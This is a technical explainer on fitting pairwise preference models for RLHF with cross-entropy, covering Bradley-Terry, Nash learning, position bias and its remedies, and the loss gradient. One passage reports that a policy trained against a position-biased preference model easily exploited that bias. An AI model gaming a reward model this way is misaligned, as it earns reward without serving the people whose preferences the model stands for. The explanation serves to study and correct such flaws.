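# Training pairwise preference models on human comparisons with cross-entropy, and what the objective recovers

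## Human comparisons and the models fitted to them

A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a person prefers the first response. Developers of language models fit preference models to records of human choices, then train a chatbot to write responses that the fitted model predicts people will prefer. They usually fit the preference model by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the choices people made. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any function, minimising cross-entropy recovers the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the first response. This is a theorem, and real training only partly meets its premises.

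### One comparison

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives an example adapted from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons. A user has heard that garlic is a natural antibiotic and asks whether it helps with colds. One response is that garlic can help but may make the user smell. The other is that garlic might be among the best natural antibiotics, so it would probably help. The human annotator chose the first response.

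A comparison records a prompt $x$, two responses $y$ and $y'$, and which response the annotator preferred. The notation $y \succ y'$ means that the annotator preferred $y$. The record doesn't include the reason for the preference, and it usually doesn't include the strength. Anthropic's early interface let annotators mark the strength on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the researchers reduced the marks to a binary signal before training on them. The preferred response may also be incorrect, because when both responses are wrong, the annotator picks the less wrong one.

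Another annotator might have chosen differently about the garlic, so the quantity of interest for a population is the preference probability, $P^*(y \succ y' \mid x)$. This is the probability that an annotator drawn from a distribution $\nu$ over people prefers $y$ to $y'$ for the prompt $x$. If seven in ten annotators would choose the response that mentions the smell, the preference probability is 0.7. A single comparison records only one annotator's choice, not this probability.

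### Why annotators choose and do not score

An annotator who scores responses must hold the same standard over hundreds of them, while choosing between two responses requires no such consistency. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) makes this argument about evaluating dialogue systems. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors saw four critiques of the same piece of work side by side and scored each. The researchers used the scores only to decide which critique was better, reasoning that human ratings are more consistent within one such task than across tasks. Scores are also coarse. In an example from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, two responses both earn a 3 out of 5 for helpfulness, although an annotator would still prefer one of them.

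Choosing between answers to a prompt also takes less skill than writing one. Jurafsky and Martin point out that people have opinions about many things they could not make themselves.

The measured evidence for this argument is thinner than its popularity might suggest. *QuRating* (2024) tests it directly, but with a language model as the judge. GPT-3.5-turbo assessed the writing style of ten documents, once by marking each from 1 to 10 and once by choosing between the two documents in each of the 45 possible pairs. Its choices agreed better with human judgments than its marks did, with rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.61. For human judges, *QuRating* relies on older work in psychology and education, going back to Thurstone in 1927. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) used eight human annotators, who chose which of two captioned images had the better-matching caption.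 Any two annotators agreed 95% of the time on average, but many of the pairs were far apart in quality, so this is little evidence of how well people agree on hard cases. Two responses from one language model are often close, and Lambert shows a pair from ChatGPT with nearly the same content, where a choice is bound to be noisy.

A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the main drawback of comparisons. With so little information in each label, a model can easily learn to rely on a feature that happened to accompany the chosen options but had nothing to do with why they were chosen.

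### From comparisons to a trained policy

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Developers then train it on example requests with suitable answers, a step called instruction tuning. Preference data usually enter after that, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers sample responses from the model, collect human comparisons between them, and fit a preference model to the comparisons. The language model, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is called the policy. Developers adjust the policy to produce responses that the preference model predicts people will prefer.

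The fitted model is a noisy approximation of the annotators' preferences, and it is trained on a small amount of data compared with what the policy has already learned from. Jurafsky and Martin warn that a policy trained only to maximize the predicted reward will typically forget what it learned in pretraining. The training objective therefore subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence.

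Developers often repeat this loop several times. Kaufmann and colleagues' generic algorithm alternates between fitting the preference model to new answers and training the policy against it. Fresh data matters for language models because, as Lambert explains, comparisons help most when the responses come from the current model or a closely related one, since different models write differently. Meta collected data for Llama 2 (2023) in 14 stages.

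*Post-training* (Mueller and Gao, 2026), part of a course at Boston University, lists two alternatives to RLHF among the common methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no preferences where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. According to Lambert, outsiders do not know how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from other language models.

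### Likelihood, cross-entropy and divergence

Fitting a model to yes-or-no choices takes a small stock of mathematics. The sigmoid turns any real number into a probability:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function gives 0.5 at $z = 0$ and about 0.73 at $z = 1$. Its inverse converts a probability to the natural logarithm of the odds. For example, a probability of 0.73 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the log of 2.7 is about 1.

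Now suppose a model gives probability $q$ to the event that the annotator prefers the first response. Write $c = 1$ if the annotator does and $c = 0$ if not. The likelihood of the observed choice is the probability the model gave it,

$$q^{c}(1-q)^{1-c}.$$

If the model gives the first response a probability $q = 0.8$ of winning, the likelihood is 0.8 if the first response wins and 0.2 if the second does. The likelihoods of independent comparisons multiply, and the product of many soon becomes inconveniently small, so statisticians add their logarithms instead. When the first response wins, the log-likelihood is $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$.

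The cross-entropy loss is the negative log-likelihood averaged over the comparisons, so the model that minimizes it also maximizes the likelihood. For the model above, the loss on a comparison is 0.22 if the first response wins and 1.61 if the second does. The loss discourages false confidence, since it would have been 4.6 if the model had given the first response a probability of 0.99 and the second had won.

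Entropy, the other half of the name, measures how uncertain an outcome is in itself. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois describe it as a degree of uncertainty about whether something will happen. For an event of probability $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

If seven in ten annotators prefer the first response, the entropy of a random annotator's choice is 0.611 nats. The entropy would be highest, at 0.693 nats, if annotators were evenly split, and zero if they all agreed.

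Put the last two numbers together. The true preference probability is 0.7 and the model predicts 0.8. Its average loss over many annotators is then $0.7 \times 0.223 + 0.3 \times 1.609 \approx 0.639$. Of this, 0.611 is the entropy, which even a perfect model would have to pay because annotators disagree. The remaining 0.028 is the KL divergence between the true and the predicted distribution:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

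The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = p$. The penalty on the policy in RLHF is also a KL divergence, but between distributions over responses instead of over the two outcomes here.

### Scores and the Bradley–Terry model

A pairwise preference model reads both responses before it gives a probability. Most RLHF systems have used something simpler, a reward model, which is a trained function

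$$r(x, y) \in \mathbb{R}$$

that gives a single response a score without seeing a second one. Jurafsky and Martin describe the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, remove the last layer, which predicts words, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number.

But nobody has observed any scores. The data are choices, and something has to connect the two. The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that the preference probability is the sigmoid of the difference between two scores:

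$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big).$$

Scores of 3 and 2 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 103 and 102. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scale. Under this formula, the cross-entropy loss on one comparison is $-\ln\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the winner's score and $r_l$ is the loser's. Gradient descent can reduce this loss through repeated small adjustments in the direction that lowers it.

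*Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a Stanford textbook by Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, derives these adjustments for the case where every item has one adjustable score. Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the gap between 1 and the probability the model gave that result. If the favourite at 0.73 wins, the gap is 0.27; if it loses, the gap is 0.73 and the correction is nearly three times as large. The textbook shows that the Elo rating system used in chess is this same procedure carried out one game at a time. Elo uses a different scale, on which a lead of 200 points corresponds to a winning probability of about 0.76.

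The convenience depends on the strong assumption that one number per response is enough to predict every comparison. The preferences of a population of annotators may not satisfy it.

### From paired comparisons to Nash learning

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in *Biometrika* in 1952, in a paper on ranking items from paired comparisons. Their model assigned one strength to each item in a fixed list. A reward model replaces the list with a function, so it can score responses no annotator has seen. Research on search engines had taken this step by 2005, when Burges and colleagues introduced RankNet, a neural network that scored documents. They trained it on pairs of documents, applying a cross-entropy loss to the sigmoid of the score difference.

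Kaufmann and colleagues date preference-based reinforcement learning to 2011, when two groups introduced it independently. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) sorts the early work by what was learned from the preferences. Some researchers learned a policy directly, some learned a reward function, and Fürnkranz and colleagues learned a preference model in 2012. The idea of modelling preferences without scores was therefore available early, though score-based models prevailed for some years.

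*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made learning from human comparisons work with deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched two clips of a program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one, typically within 3 to 5 seconds. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula and cross-entropy, while training the policy on the model's current predictions and using it to generate new clips. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which a reward function is hard to write by hand. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning what people wanted. Bradley–Terry implies that errors vanish as the gap in reward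 between two clips widens, but people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate, so the researchers adjusted the formula to assume a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, first circulated in December 2023, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) returned to the preference model and applied it to language models. They train a function of a prompt and two responses by cross-entropy and interpret its output as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response to the second. Because this function doesn't score responses individually, the policy can't be trained to maximize a score. Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy whose answers randomly drawn annotators would prefer at least half the time, on average, when compared with any policy's answers to the same prompts. If two competing policies both meet this condition,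 neither side can gain by switching to another policy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

An example from Munos and colleagues shows why one might want an equilibrium policy instead of one that maximises a reward score. There are three possible responses and three types of people in equal numbers. The first type prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, the second prefers $y_1$ to $y_3$, the third prefers $y_3$ to $y_2$, and each type is indifferent about everything else. Across the population, each of these preferences holds with probability 2/3, so they form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. Now let the first type become very slightly rarer than the others. A Bradley–Terry reward model then scores $y_1$ a little above the rest, and a policy that maximises the score gives $y_1$ every time. If the first type becomes slightly more common instead,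 that policy jumps to $y_2$. The equilibrium hardly moves in either case. Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is better aligned with the diversity of human preferences. Its stability follows from the arithmetic, but whether a random mixture serves people better than one fixed answer is a question of values.

Munos and colleagues deliberately kept their experiments on summarising text modest. The best of their new policies beat a conventional RLHF policy about 60% of the time, as judged by the language model PaLM 2 Large. They caution against treating this as a fair comparison, because the two policies were trained against different preference models, and either model might have been the better fit.

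## The pairwise preference model

The output of a pairwise preference model is a number between 0 and 1:

$$P_\theta(y \succ y' \mid x) \in [0,1].$$

The subscript $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of a neural network. The model's output estimates the preference probability. If seven in ten annotators would choose the garlic response that mentions the smell, a perfect model returns 0.7 when that response comes first and 0.3 when it comes second.

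The two numbers sum to one, as antisymmetry requires:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) + P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 1.$$

An annotator comparing two responses must pick exactly one, so the probabilities of preferring each response to the other sum to 1, provided the order on the screen doesn't affect the choice. A response therefore has probability 1/2 of being preferred to an identical copy of itself. When training a policy, Munos and colleagues subtract this value as a baseline from each predicted preference, which makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

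Antisymmetry is simpler to state in log-odds. Let $s(y \succ y' \mid x)$ be the log-odds of $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, so that $P = \sigma(s)$. A probability of 0.7 has log-odds of 0.85, and a probability of 0.3 has log-odds of −0.85. Antisymmetry therefore means that $s$ changes sign when the responses are swapped. A Bradley–Terry reward model satisfies this because its log-odds are a difference of two scores. Antisymmetry does not guarantee that such scores exist, however. The rock-paper-scissors population in the previous section has antisymmetric preferences, but no assignment of scores reproduces them.

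### Reward models and prompted judges

Munos and colleagues built a reward model and a preference model from the same kind of network, so the two differ mainly in their inputs. The reward model's input contained a text and one summary of it, while the preference model's contained the text and two summaries. They took a single number from each network's output. A sigmoid converts the preference model's number into a probability without subtracting a second score, and that number can depend on how the two summaries relate to each other.

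A prompted judge is harder to tell from a pairwise preference model, since the two can take identical inputs. The judge is a language model prompted to compare two responses without first being trained on the human comparisons. Munos and colleagues used the same prompt wording for both. They gave it to PaLM 2 Large, the judge in their comparison of policies, and counted how often it answered "1" and "2" over 2,000 samples. They also used it to set up their own preference model, which they then trained on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. PaLM 2 Large's answers may well agree with the annotators' choices, but it was not trained on those choices, so the theorem about what cross-entropy recovers doesn't apply to it.

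### Reading both responses together

Most pairwise preference models take the prompt and both responses as a single input text. The network is usually a Transformer, which computes a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Its attention mechanism lets the numbers for a token in one response depend on other tokens, including those in the other response.

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-BLENDER*, used this design to choose among the outputs of 11 language models. They argue that good responses can differ by only a few words but greatly in helpfulness or harm, and that a network scoring each response alone may not detect this. Their PairRanker, or PairRM, joins the prompt and two candidates into one sequence, with a special marker before each part. The numbers the network computes at each marker summarize the part that follows. A small additional network combines the prompt's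 summary with each candidate's summary to score that candidate. The first candidate's score minus the second's expresses the model's confidence in the first.

A candidate's score can change when its opponent changes, so these scores are not rewards. Jiang and colleagues took the labels not from human choices but from automatic metrics such as BERTScore, which measure how closely a candidate resembles a reference answer. Their model therefore estimates which candidate does better on these metrics. The same architecture would estimate the preference probability if they trained it on human comparisons.

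Munos and colleagues instead start from a language model's ability to answer questions. They prompt the model to act as an expert rater, give it the text and the two summaries, and ask it to "output 1 or 2 to indicate which summary is better". A language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token it might produce next. They pass the logit of one arbitrarily chosen token through a sigmoid. The choice of token can be arbitrary because training adjusts the network until that logit predicts the annotators' choices.

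Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, keep the model's own way of answering. Their prompt asks for "A" if the first response is better and "B" if the second is. Let $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ be the logits of the two labels. Restricted to these labels, the probability of "A" is

$$\frac{e^{Z_A}}{e^{Z_A}+e^{Z_B}} = \sigma(Z_A - Z_B).$$

Predicting a label token is thus equivalent to applying a sigmoid to the difference between two logits. The generative form is attractive because it allows a first stage of training that needs no preference labels. Wang and colleagues train the network to write two responses to a prompt, then fine-tune it on labelled pairs. They chose this form after a preliminary test in which it did better than a reward model on unfamiliar data, though worse on data like the training set.

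Some newer generative models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026), one model writes a list of criteria for the prompt and a second model applies them to the two responses. Training rewards the second model when its verdict matches the recorded preference (and when its answer has the right format). Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the first response. If the second model always picks that response, it matches a random annotator 70% of the time, but if it picks that response in 70% of its samples, it matches only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). The reward therefore favours always giving the majority verdict, so the share of sampled verdicts for a response does not estimate the preference probability.

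### Embedding each response once

Reading responses in pairs becomes expensive when there are many of them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a General Preference Model that processes each response separately, as a reward model does, but returns a vector instead of a single score. The vector $v_{y|x}$ has $2k$ coordinates. The log-odds for a pair are

$$s(y \succ y' \mid x) = \langle R\,v_{y|x},\; v_{y'|x} \rangle, \qquad P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(s(y \succ y' \mid x)\big),$$

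where the angle brackets denote the inner product and $R$ is a fixed matrix with $k$ copies of the block

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each block turns one pair of coordinates through a right angle.

When $k=1$ and the vectors are $(a,b)$ and $(a',b')$, the formula gives $s = ab' - ba'$. Swapping the responses gives $a'b - b'a = -s$, so the model is antisymmetric whatever vectors the network produces. If every vector has the form $(r, 1)$, where $r$ is a score for the response, then $s = r - r'$ and the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

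Vectors can also represent cycles. If three responses lie a third of a turn apart on a circle of radius 1, the log-odds for a pair are the sine of the angle from the first response to the second. Each response therefore beats the next one around the circle with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 0.70. Zhang and colleagues also scale every vector to length 1, and they multiply the contribution of each coordinate pair by a non-negative weight that the network computes from the prompt. A weight of 0.8 lowers the log-odds to 0.69 and the probability to 2/3, which reproduces the cycle in the example from Munos and colleagues.

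Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with $2K$ coordinates can represent any antisymmetric table of log-odds among $K$ responses. This result is weaker than the word "general" suggests, because the number of coordinates needed grows with the number of responses. A table for 100 responses can require 100 coordinates even with the best choice of vectors, while the models in the experiments had between 2 and 8. The theorem also guarantees only that suitable vectors exist, not that a network can learn to compute them from text.

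To test the model on cycles, the researchers built four datasets from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated responses. Each dataset contained a cycle through three qualities, such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. On pairs not seen in training, the General Preference Model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry reward models got between 50% and 63% right. The Bradley–Terry models had little room to do better, because no ranking can agree with more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle. The experiment shows that the architecture can learn cycles, but not how common they are in annotators' preferences, because the researchers built the cycles into the data.

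### The cost of ranking many responses

$K$ responses form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. A network that takes two responses as input needs one call per pair, or two if it takes the pair in both orders. The General Preference Model needs only $K$ calls. It then uses the stored vectors to calculate the log-odds for every pair, which takes little computation. The table gives these counts for the 11 candidates in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues.

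| Method | Network calls for $K$ responses | $K = 11$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | $K$ | 11 | one score per response |
| General Preference Model | $K$ | 11 | a probability for every pair |
| Joint reading, one order | $K(K-1)/2$ | 55 | a probability for every pair |
| Joint reading, both orders | $K(K-1)$ | 110 | two estimates for every pair |
| Joint reading, current best against the next | $2(K-1)$ | 20 | one winner |
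| Joint reading, each against one reference | $2K$ | 22 | one score per response |

Jiang and colleagues offer a shortcut that compares the best candidate so far with the next one, in both orders, and keeps the winner. It produces no full ranking, and if the preferences form a cycle, the final winner depends on the sequence in which the candidates are compared. They found that using all the pairs worked better and made that their default. Wang and colleagues use a different shortcut, in which a language model writes one reference response and each candidate is scored by its probability of beating it. Because each candidate gets a single number, the ranking can't show any cycle the underlying model has learned.

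The total compute depends on the length of each call as well as the number of calls. A joint call is longer than a single-response call because it processes two responses, and it takes longer still if the model reasons before giving its verdict.

### Why the order of the responses matters

A network that reads two responses in sequence can output a 0.8 probability that the first is preferred, whichever order they are in. These predictions are inconsistent because an annotator can't prefer each response to the other. An ordinary Transformer doesn't force the two probabilities to sum to one, because swapping the responses changes its input.

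Two features of the architecture make the model's preference depend on the order of the responses. A Transformer encodes the position of every token, so the same response produces different activations in the first slot than in the second. Many language models also use causal attention, in which a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the network processes the first response without information about the second but can use the first when processing the second. The readout can add further bias if the network tends to give "1" a higher logit than "2" regardless of the texts.

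The usual notation can hide the problem. Munos and colleagues write their training loss as $-\ln P_\theta(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$, with the preferred response $y_w$ always first. This is harmless for an antisymmetric function, which they assume. But an ordinary network trained on pairs in that order could bring its loss close to zero by always favouring the first response, without learning anything about the texts.

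### How large the order effects are

Generative reward models from 2026 still change their verdicts when the order of the responses is swapped. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 comparisons about chat, safety and reasoning. They scored the models in the usual way and by a stricter rule that counts a comparison as correct only if the verdict is right in both orders.

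| Version of Qwen3-4B | Usual accuracy | Right in both orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no further training | 78.6% | 69.7% | 8.9 points |
| Reinforcement learning on labelled comparisons | 80.0% | 71.4% | 8.6 points |
| ConsistRM | 80.3% | 74.2% | 6.1 points |

If the usual score reflects one order per comparison, the last column gives the share of comparisons that the model got right in that order and wrong in the other. This share is about one in eleven for the untrained version. Some verdicts presumably also changed from wrong to right, so the total share of reversals would be higher. Random sampling can't explain the reversals, because the models always produced their most probable next token.

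Reinforcement learning on labels hardly narrowed the gap, and conventional supervised training may have widened it. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on labelled comparisons from the dataset HelpSteer3. Its accuracy on RewardBench, scored the usual way, rose from 78.6% to 79.8%, while its accuracy on JudgeBench, scored by the both-orders rule, fell from 50.0% to 43.7%. The two benchmarks contain different questions, so response order may not fully explain the difference. Under the both-orders rule, a judge that guesses at random in each order scores 25%, and one that always picks the first response scores zero, so the 30.2% that Llama-3.1-8B reached on JudgeBench after reinforcement learning is a poor result.

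These figures measure only whether the model's preferred response changes with the order, so they miss changes in probability that leave the preference the same. If a model gives a response a probability of 0.9 when it is shown first and 0.6 when it is shown second, it prefers that response both times and passes the test, but at least one of the two numbers is a poor estimate of the preference probability. Conversely, a change from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a reversal but hardly matters.

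### Removing the order effect

The simplest remedy is to randomise the order of the responses during training, so that a network can't lower its loss by always favouring the first position. Jiang and colleagues shuffle every training pair for this reason. Xu and colleagues do the same when they train their judge, and report that it greatly reduces position bias. Zhang and colleagues, however, describe the output of models that read both responses together as still "highly asymmetric" after shuffling. Both assessments can be right, because shuffling rewards antisymmetry but doesn't guarantee it, so a large bias can shrink greatly and still be noticeable.

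Averaging over both orders removes the inconsistency exactly. Let $f(y,y')$ be the network's logit when $y$ comes first, and define

$$g(y,y') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(y,y') - f(y',y)\big].$$

Swapping the responses gives

$$g(y',y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(y',y) - f(y,y')\big] = -g(y,y'),$$

so $\sigma(g)$ is antisymmetric whatever the network does. The part that the subtraction removes is

$$h(y,y') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(y,y') + f(y',y)\big],$$

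which is the network's lean towards whichever response comes first.

Suppose the logit is 2 with $y$ first and −1 with $y'$ first. The network then gives $y$ a probability of 0.88 when it comes first and 0.73 when it comes second. The lean $h$ is 0.5 and the corrected logit $g$ is 1.5, so the probability of $y$ becomes 0.82 in either order.

The correction can also improve the fit. If the annotator preferred $y$, the cross-entropy loss is 0.127 with $y$ first and 0.313 with $y$ second, an average of 0.220. The loss on the corrected logit is 0.201. For any comparison and any network, the loss at the average of the two logits is never more than the average of the two losses, because $-\ln\sigma$ is convex. Averaging the logits therefore cannot raise the loss on data that contain both orders equally often.

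PairRanker's default ranking rule applies this subtraction, without the factor of one half, and sums the results over all opponents. Wang and colleagues average probabilities instead of logits, using the probability of "A" when the response comes first and of "B" when it comes second. In the example this gives 0.81 instead of 0.82. Their average is also antisymmetric, provided the probabilities of "A" and "B" sum to one in each order. Xu and colleagues average verdicts, so a response scores 1 if it wins in both orders, 1/2 if it wins in one and 0 if it wins in neither. When preparing DPO data, they discard any pair on which the two verdicts disagree. That probably removes many close pairs, where a small lean is enough to change the verdict.

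Averaging over both orders doubles the number of calls, and it can't supply information the network lacks. If a network always favors the first response by the same margin, its average is exactly 1/2 for every pair, which is consistent but doesn't indicate which response is better.

A consistency penalty moves the extra computation from use to training. The developer runs each training pair through the network in both orders and adds a term such as $\lambda\,h(y,y')^2$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets its weight. The trained model then needs only one call per pair. A network that outputs 1/2 for every pair incurs no penalty, so the term only makes sense alongside cross-entropy. Some order dependence also remains on new pairs, since training pushes $h$ towards zero only on the training pairs.

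ConsistRM instead trains the model to give stable verdicts on the same input. Liang and colleagues have the model judge each input eight times during training, then combine the majority view with the model's past verdicts to make a label. They reward verdicts that match this label, with a small bonus for written critiques that resemble one another. Nothing in the reward compares the two orders, so the smaller gap in the table is a side effect.

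## The cross-entropy objective on binary labels

Let the label $c$ be 1 if the annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ and 0 otherwise, and write $P$ for the model's output $P_\theta(y \succ y' \mid x)$. Minus the logarithm of the likelihood, $P^{c}(1-P)^{1-c}$, gives the cross-entropy loss on one comparison:

$$\ell(\theta) = -c\,\ln P - (1-c)\,\ln(1-P).$$

Only one of the two terms counts for any given label, because the other has a factor of zero.

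### Averaging over prompts, responses and annotators

Training minimises the average of this loss over many comparisons. For unlimited data, Munos and colleagues write the average as an expectation over four random draws:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\,x\sim\rho,\;\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;\; y'\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid x),\;\; Z\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\theta)\big].$$

The prompt $x$ is drawn from a distribution $\rho$, such as the requests users send to a chatbot. A policy $\pi$ generates the response $y$, and a policy $\pi'$ generates $y'$. The two policies may be the same, or they may be an older and a newer version of the same chatbot. An annotator $Z$ is then drawn from $\nu$ and chooses between $y$ and $y'$, which sets the label.

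In this set-up, each annotator has a definite preference between any two responses. For a given prompt and pair, the label therefore varies only because annotators differ, and its average is the preference probability $P^*(y \succ y' \mid x)$. The formula also assumes that annotators come from the same distribution $\nu$ for every prompt.

Training on a real dataset replaces the expectation with an average over a finite number of records, which are not always independent. For example, the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, asked annotators to rank several responses and then split each ranking into all its pairs (Tang and Feng, 2025, *Beyond Pairwise*). A ranking of four responses yields six comparisons by one person, which carry less information than six comparisons by six people. The expected loss is still the same if the annotator would have made the same choices when shown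 each pair separately.

### The shorter form

Many papers write the loss with a single term. If the annotator prefers $y$, the loss above is $-\ln P_\theta(y \succ y' \mid x)$. If the annotator prefers $y'$, it is $-\ln\big(1 - P_\theta(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$, which for an antisymmetric model equals $-\ln P_\theta(y' \succ y \mid x)$. Both cases then have the same form,

$$\ell(\theta) = -\ln P_\theta(y_w \succ y_l \mid x),$$

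where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser.

The two forms can give different losses if the network is not antisymmetric. The network from the previous section gives $y$ a probability of 0.88 when $y$ comes first and 0.73 when it comes second. If the annotator prefers $y'$, the two-term loss with $y$ first is $-\ln(1 - 0.88) = 2.12$. The shorter form puts the winner $y'$ first, where the network gives it a probability of $1 - 0.73 = 0.27$, so the loss is $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$.

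### When the winner always comes first

If the winner comes first in every training input, a network that reads both responses together can fall into the trap described earlier and ignore the texts. It outputs a large constant logit $b$, and its loss is

$$-\ln\sigma(b) = \ln(1+e^{-b}),$$

which is 0.69 at $b=0$, 0.007 at $b=5$ and 0.00005 at $b=10$. In the limit the network outputs 1 for every pair and the loss is zero. A network that returned the true preference probability would do worse. On a pair that splits annotators 70 to 30, its average loss would be 0.61.

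*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) uses this loss and, in an appendix, describes the true preference probability as the loss's global minimiser. This is correct only if the model is constrained to be antisymmetric. In the same appendix, the paper warns that the loss may lead a model to favour the first response.

Writing out both terms doesn't help if the winner still comes first in every record, because the label is then always 1. An antisymmetric model avoids the trap, since a constant output must satisfy $P + P = 1$ and so can only be 1/2. Random order avoids it too. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* averages the loss over the two orders,

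$$-\tfrac12 \ln P_\theta(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) - \tfrac12 \ln\big(1 - P_\theta(y_l \succ y_w \mid x)\big).$$

A network with a constant output $q$ now has a loss of $-\tfrac12\ln q - \tfrac12\ln(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 1/2$, where it equals 0.69. To get a lower loss, the network must use the texts. Some position bias remained, and the researchers found that a policy trained against the model could easily exploit this bias, so they compared the model's outputs in both orders whenever they needed a verdict.

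*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) shows how a constant offset can mislead. A predictor picked the preferred reply 94.9% of the time when that reply came first, but only 19.2% of the time when it came second. The average is only 57%, so a developer who tested only pairs with the preferred reply first would have greatly overestimated the predictor's accuracy.

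Storing both orders of a pair as separate records can leak training data into the test set. In the same project, one dataset had two rows per pair, identical except for their sign, and the test set contained exact negatives of training rows. Developers can prevent this by assigning whole pairs, not single rows, to the training or test set.

Munos and colleagues don't mention the order in which they filled the two summary slots in their prompt, but they probably randomised it or enforced antisymmetry in some other way. Read literally, their winner-first loss puts every preferred summary in the first slot. They count a prediction as correct if $P_\theta(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) \ge 0.5$, so a network that always favoured the first slot would score 100% on winner-first test pairs and about 50% on shuffled ones. Their model peaked at about 78%, which fits neither.

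### The gradient is the prediction minus the label

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes with the logit $s$, where $P = \sigma(s)$. The derivative of the sigmoid is $P(1-P)$, so the derivative of $\ln P$ is $1-P$ and the derivative of $\ln(1-P)$ is $-P$. Hence

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s} = -c(1-P) + (1-c)P = P - c.$$

Each gradient descent step raises the logit if the first response won and lowers it if the first response lost. As with the Bradley–Terry scores described earlier, the size of the change is proportional to 1 minus the probability the model gave the actual result.

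Cross-entropy strongly corrects confident mistakes. When the model outputs $P = 0.99$ and the label is $c = 0$, the gradient with respect to the logit is 0.99. Under the squared error $(P-c)^2$, it would be $2(P-c)P(1-P)$, or about 0.02, and the model would be slow to recover.

The chain rule carries the correction to the network's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = (P-c)\,\nabla_\theta\, s.$$

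The factor $P-c$ is the same for every architecture, and it also explains the constant solution. When every label is 1, $P-1$ is negative on every comparison, so training keeps raising the offset. When the order within each pair is random, half the labels raise the offset and half lower it.

Now suppose three annotators label one pair, and $y$ wins twice and loses once. The gradients add up to

$$2(P-1) + P = 3P - 2,$$

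which is zero at $P = 2/3$.

| Model's output $P$ | Gradient from each win | Gradient from the loss | Sum | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.637 |
| 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.838 |

When the predicted probability of a win is 0.50, the two wins contribute more to the gradient than the one loss, so a gradient step raises the logit. At 0.90, the one loss contributes more than both wins, so the step lowers the logit. At 2/3, each label still contributes to the gradient, but the contributions cancel, and the average cross-entropy is 0.637 nats, the entropy of a two-to-one split.

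If a pair has only one label, the loss pushes $P$ all the way to 0 or 1. For example, if $y$ won, the gradient $P-1$ stays negative until $P$ reaches 1. Most preference data have one label per pair, so a network can learn an intermediate probability only because its parameters also affect its outputs on similar pairs with different winners.

### Ties and soft labels

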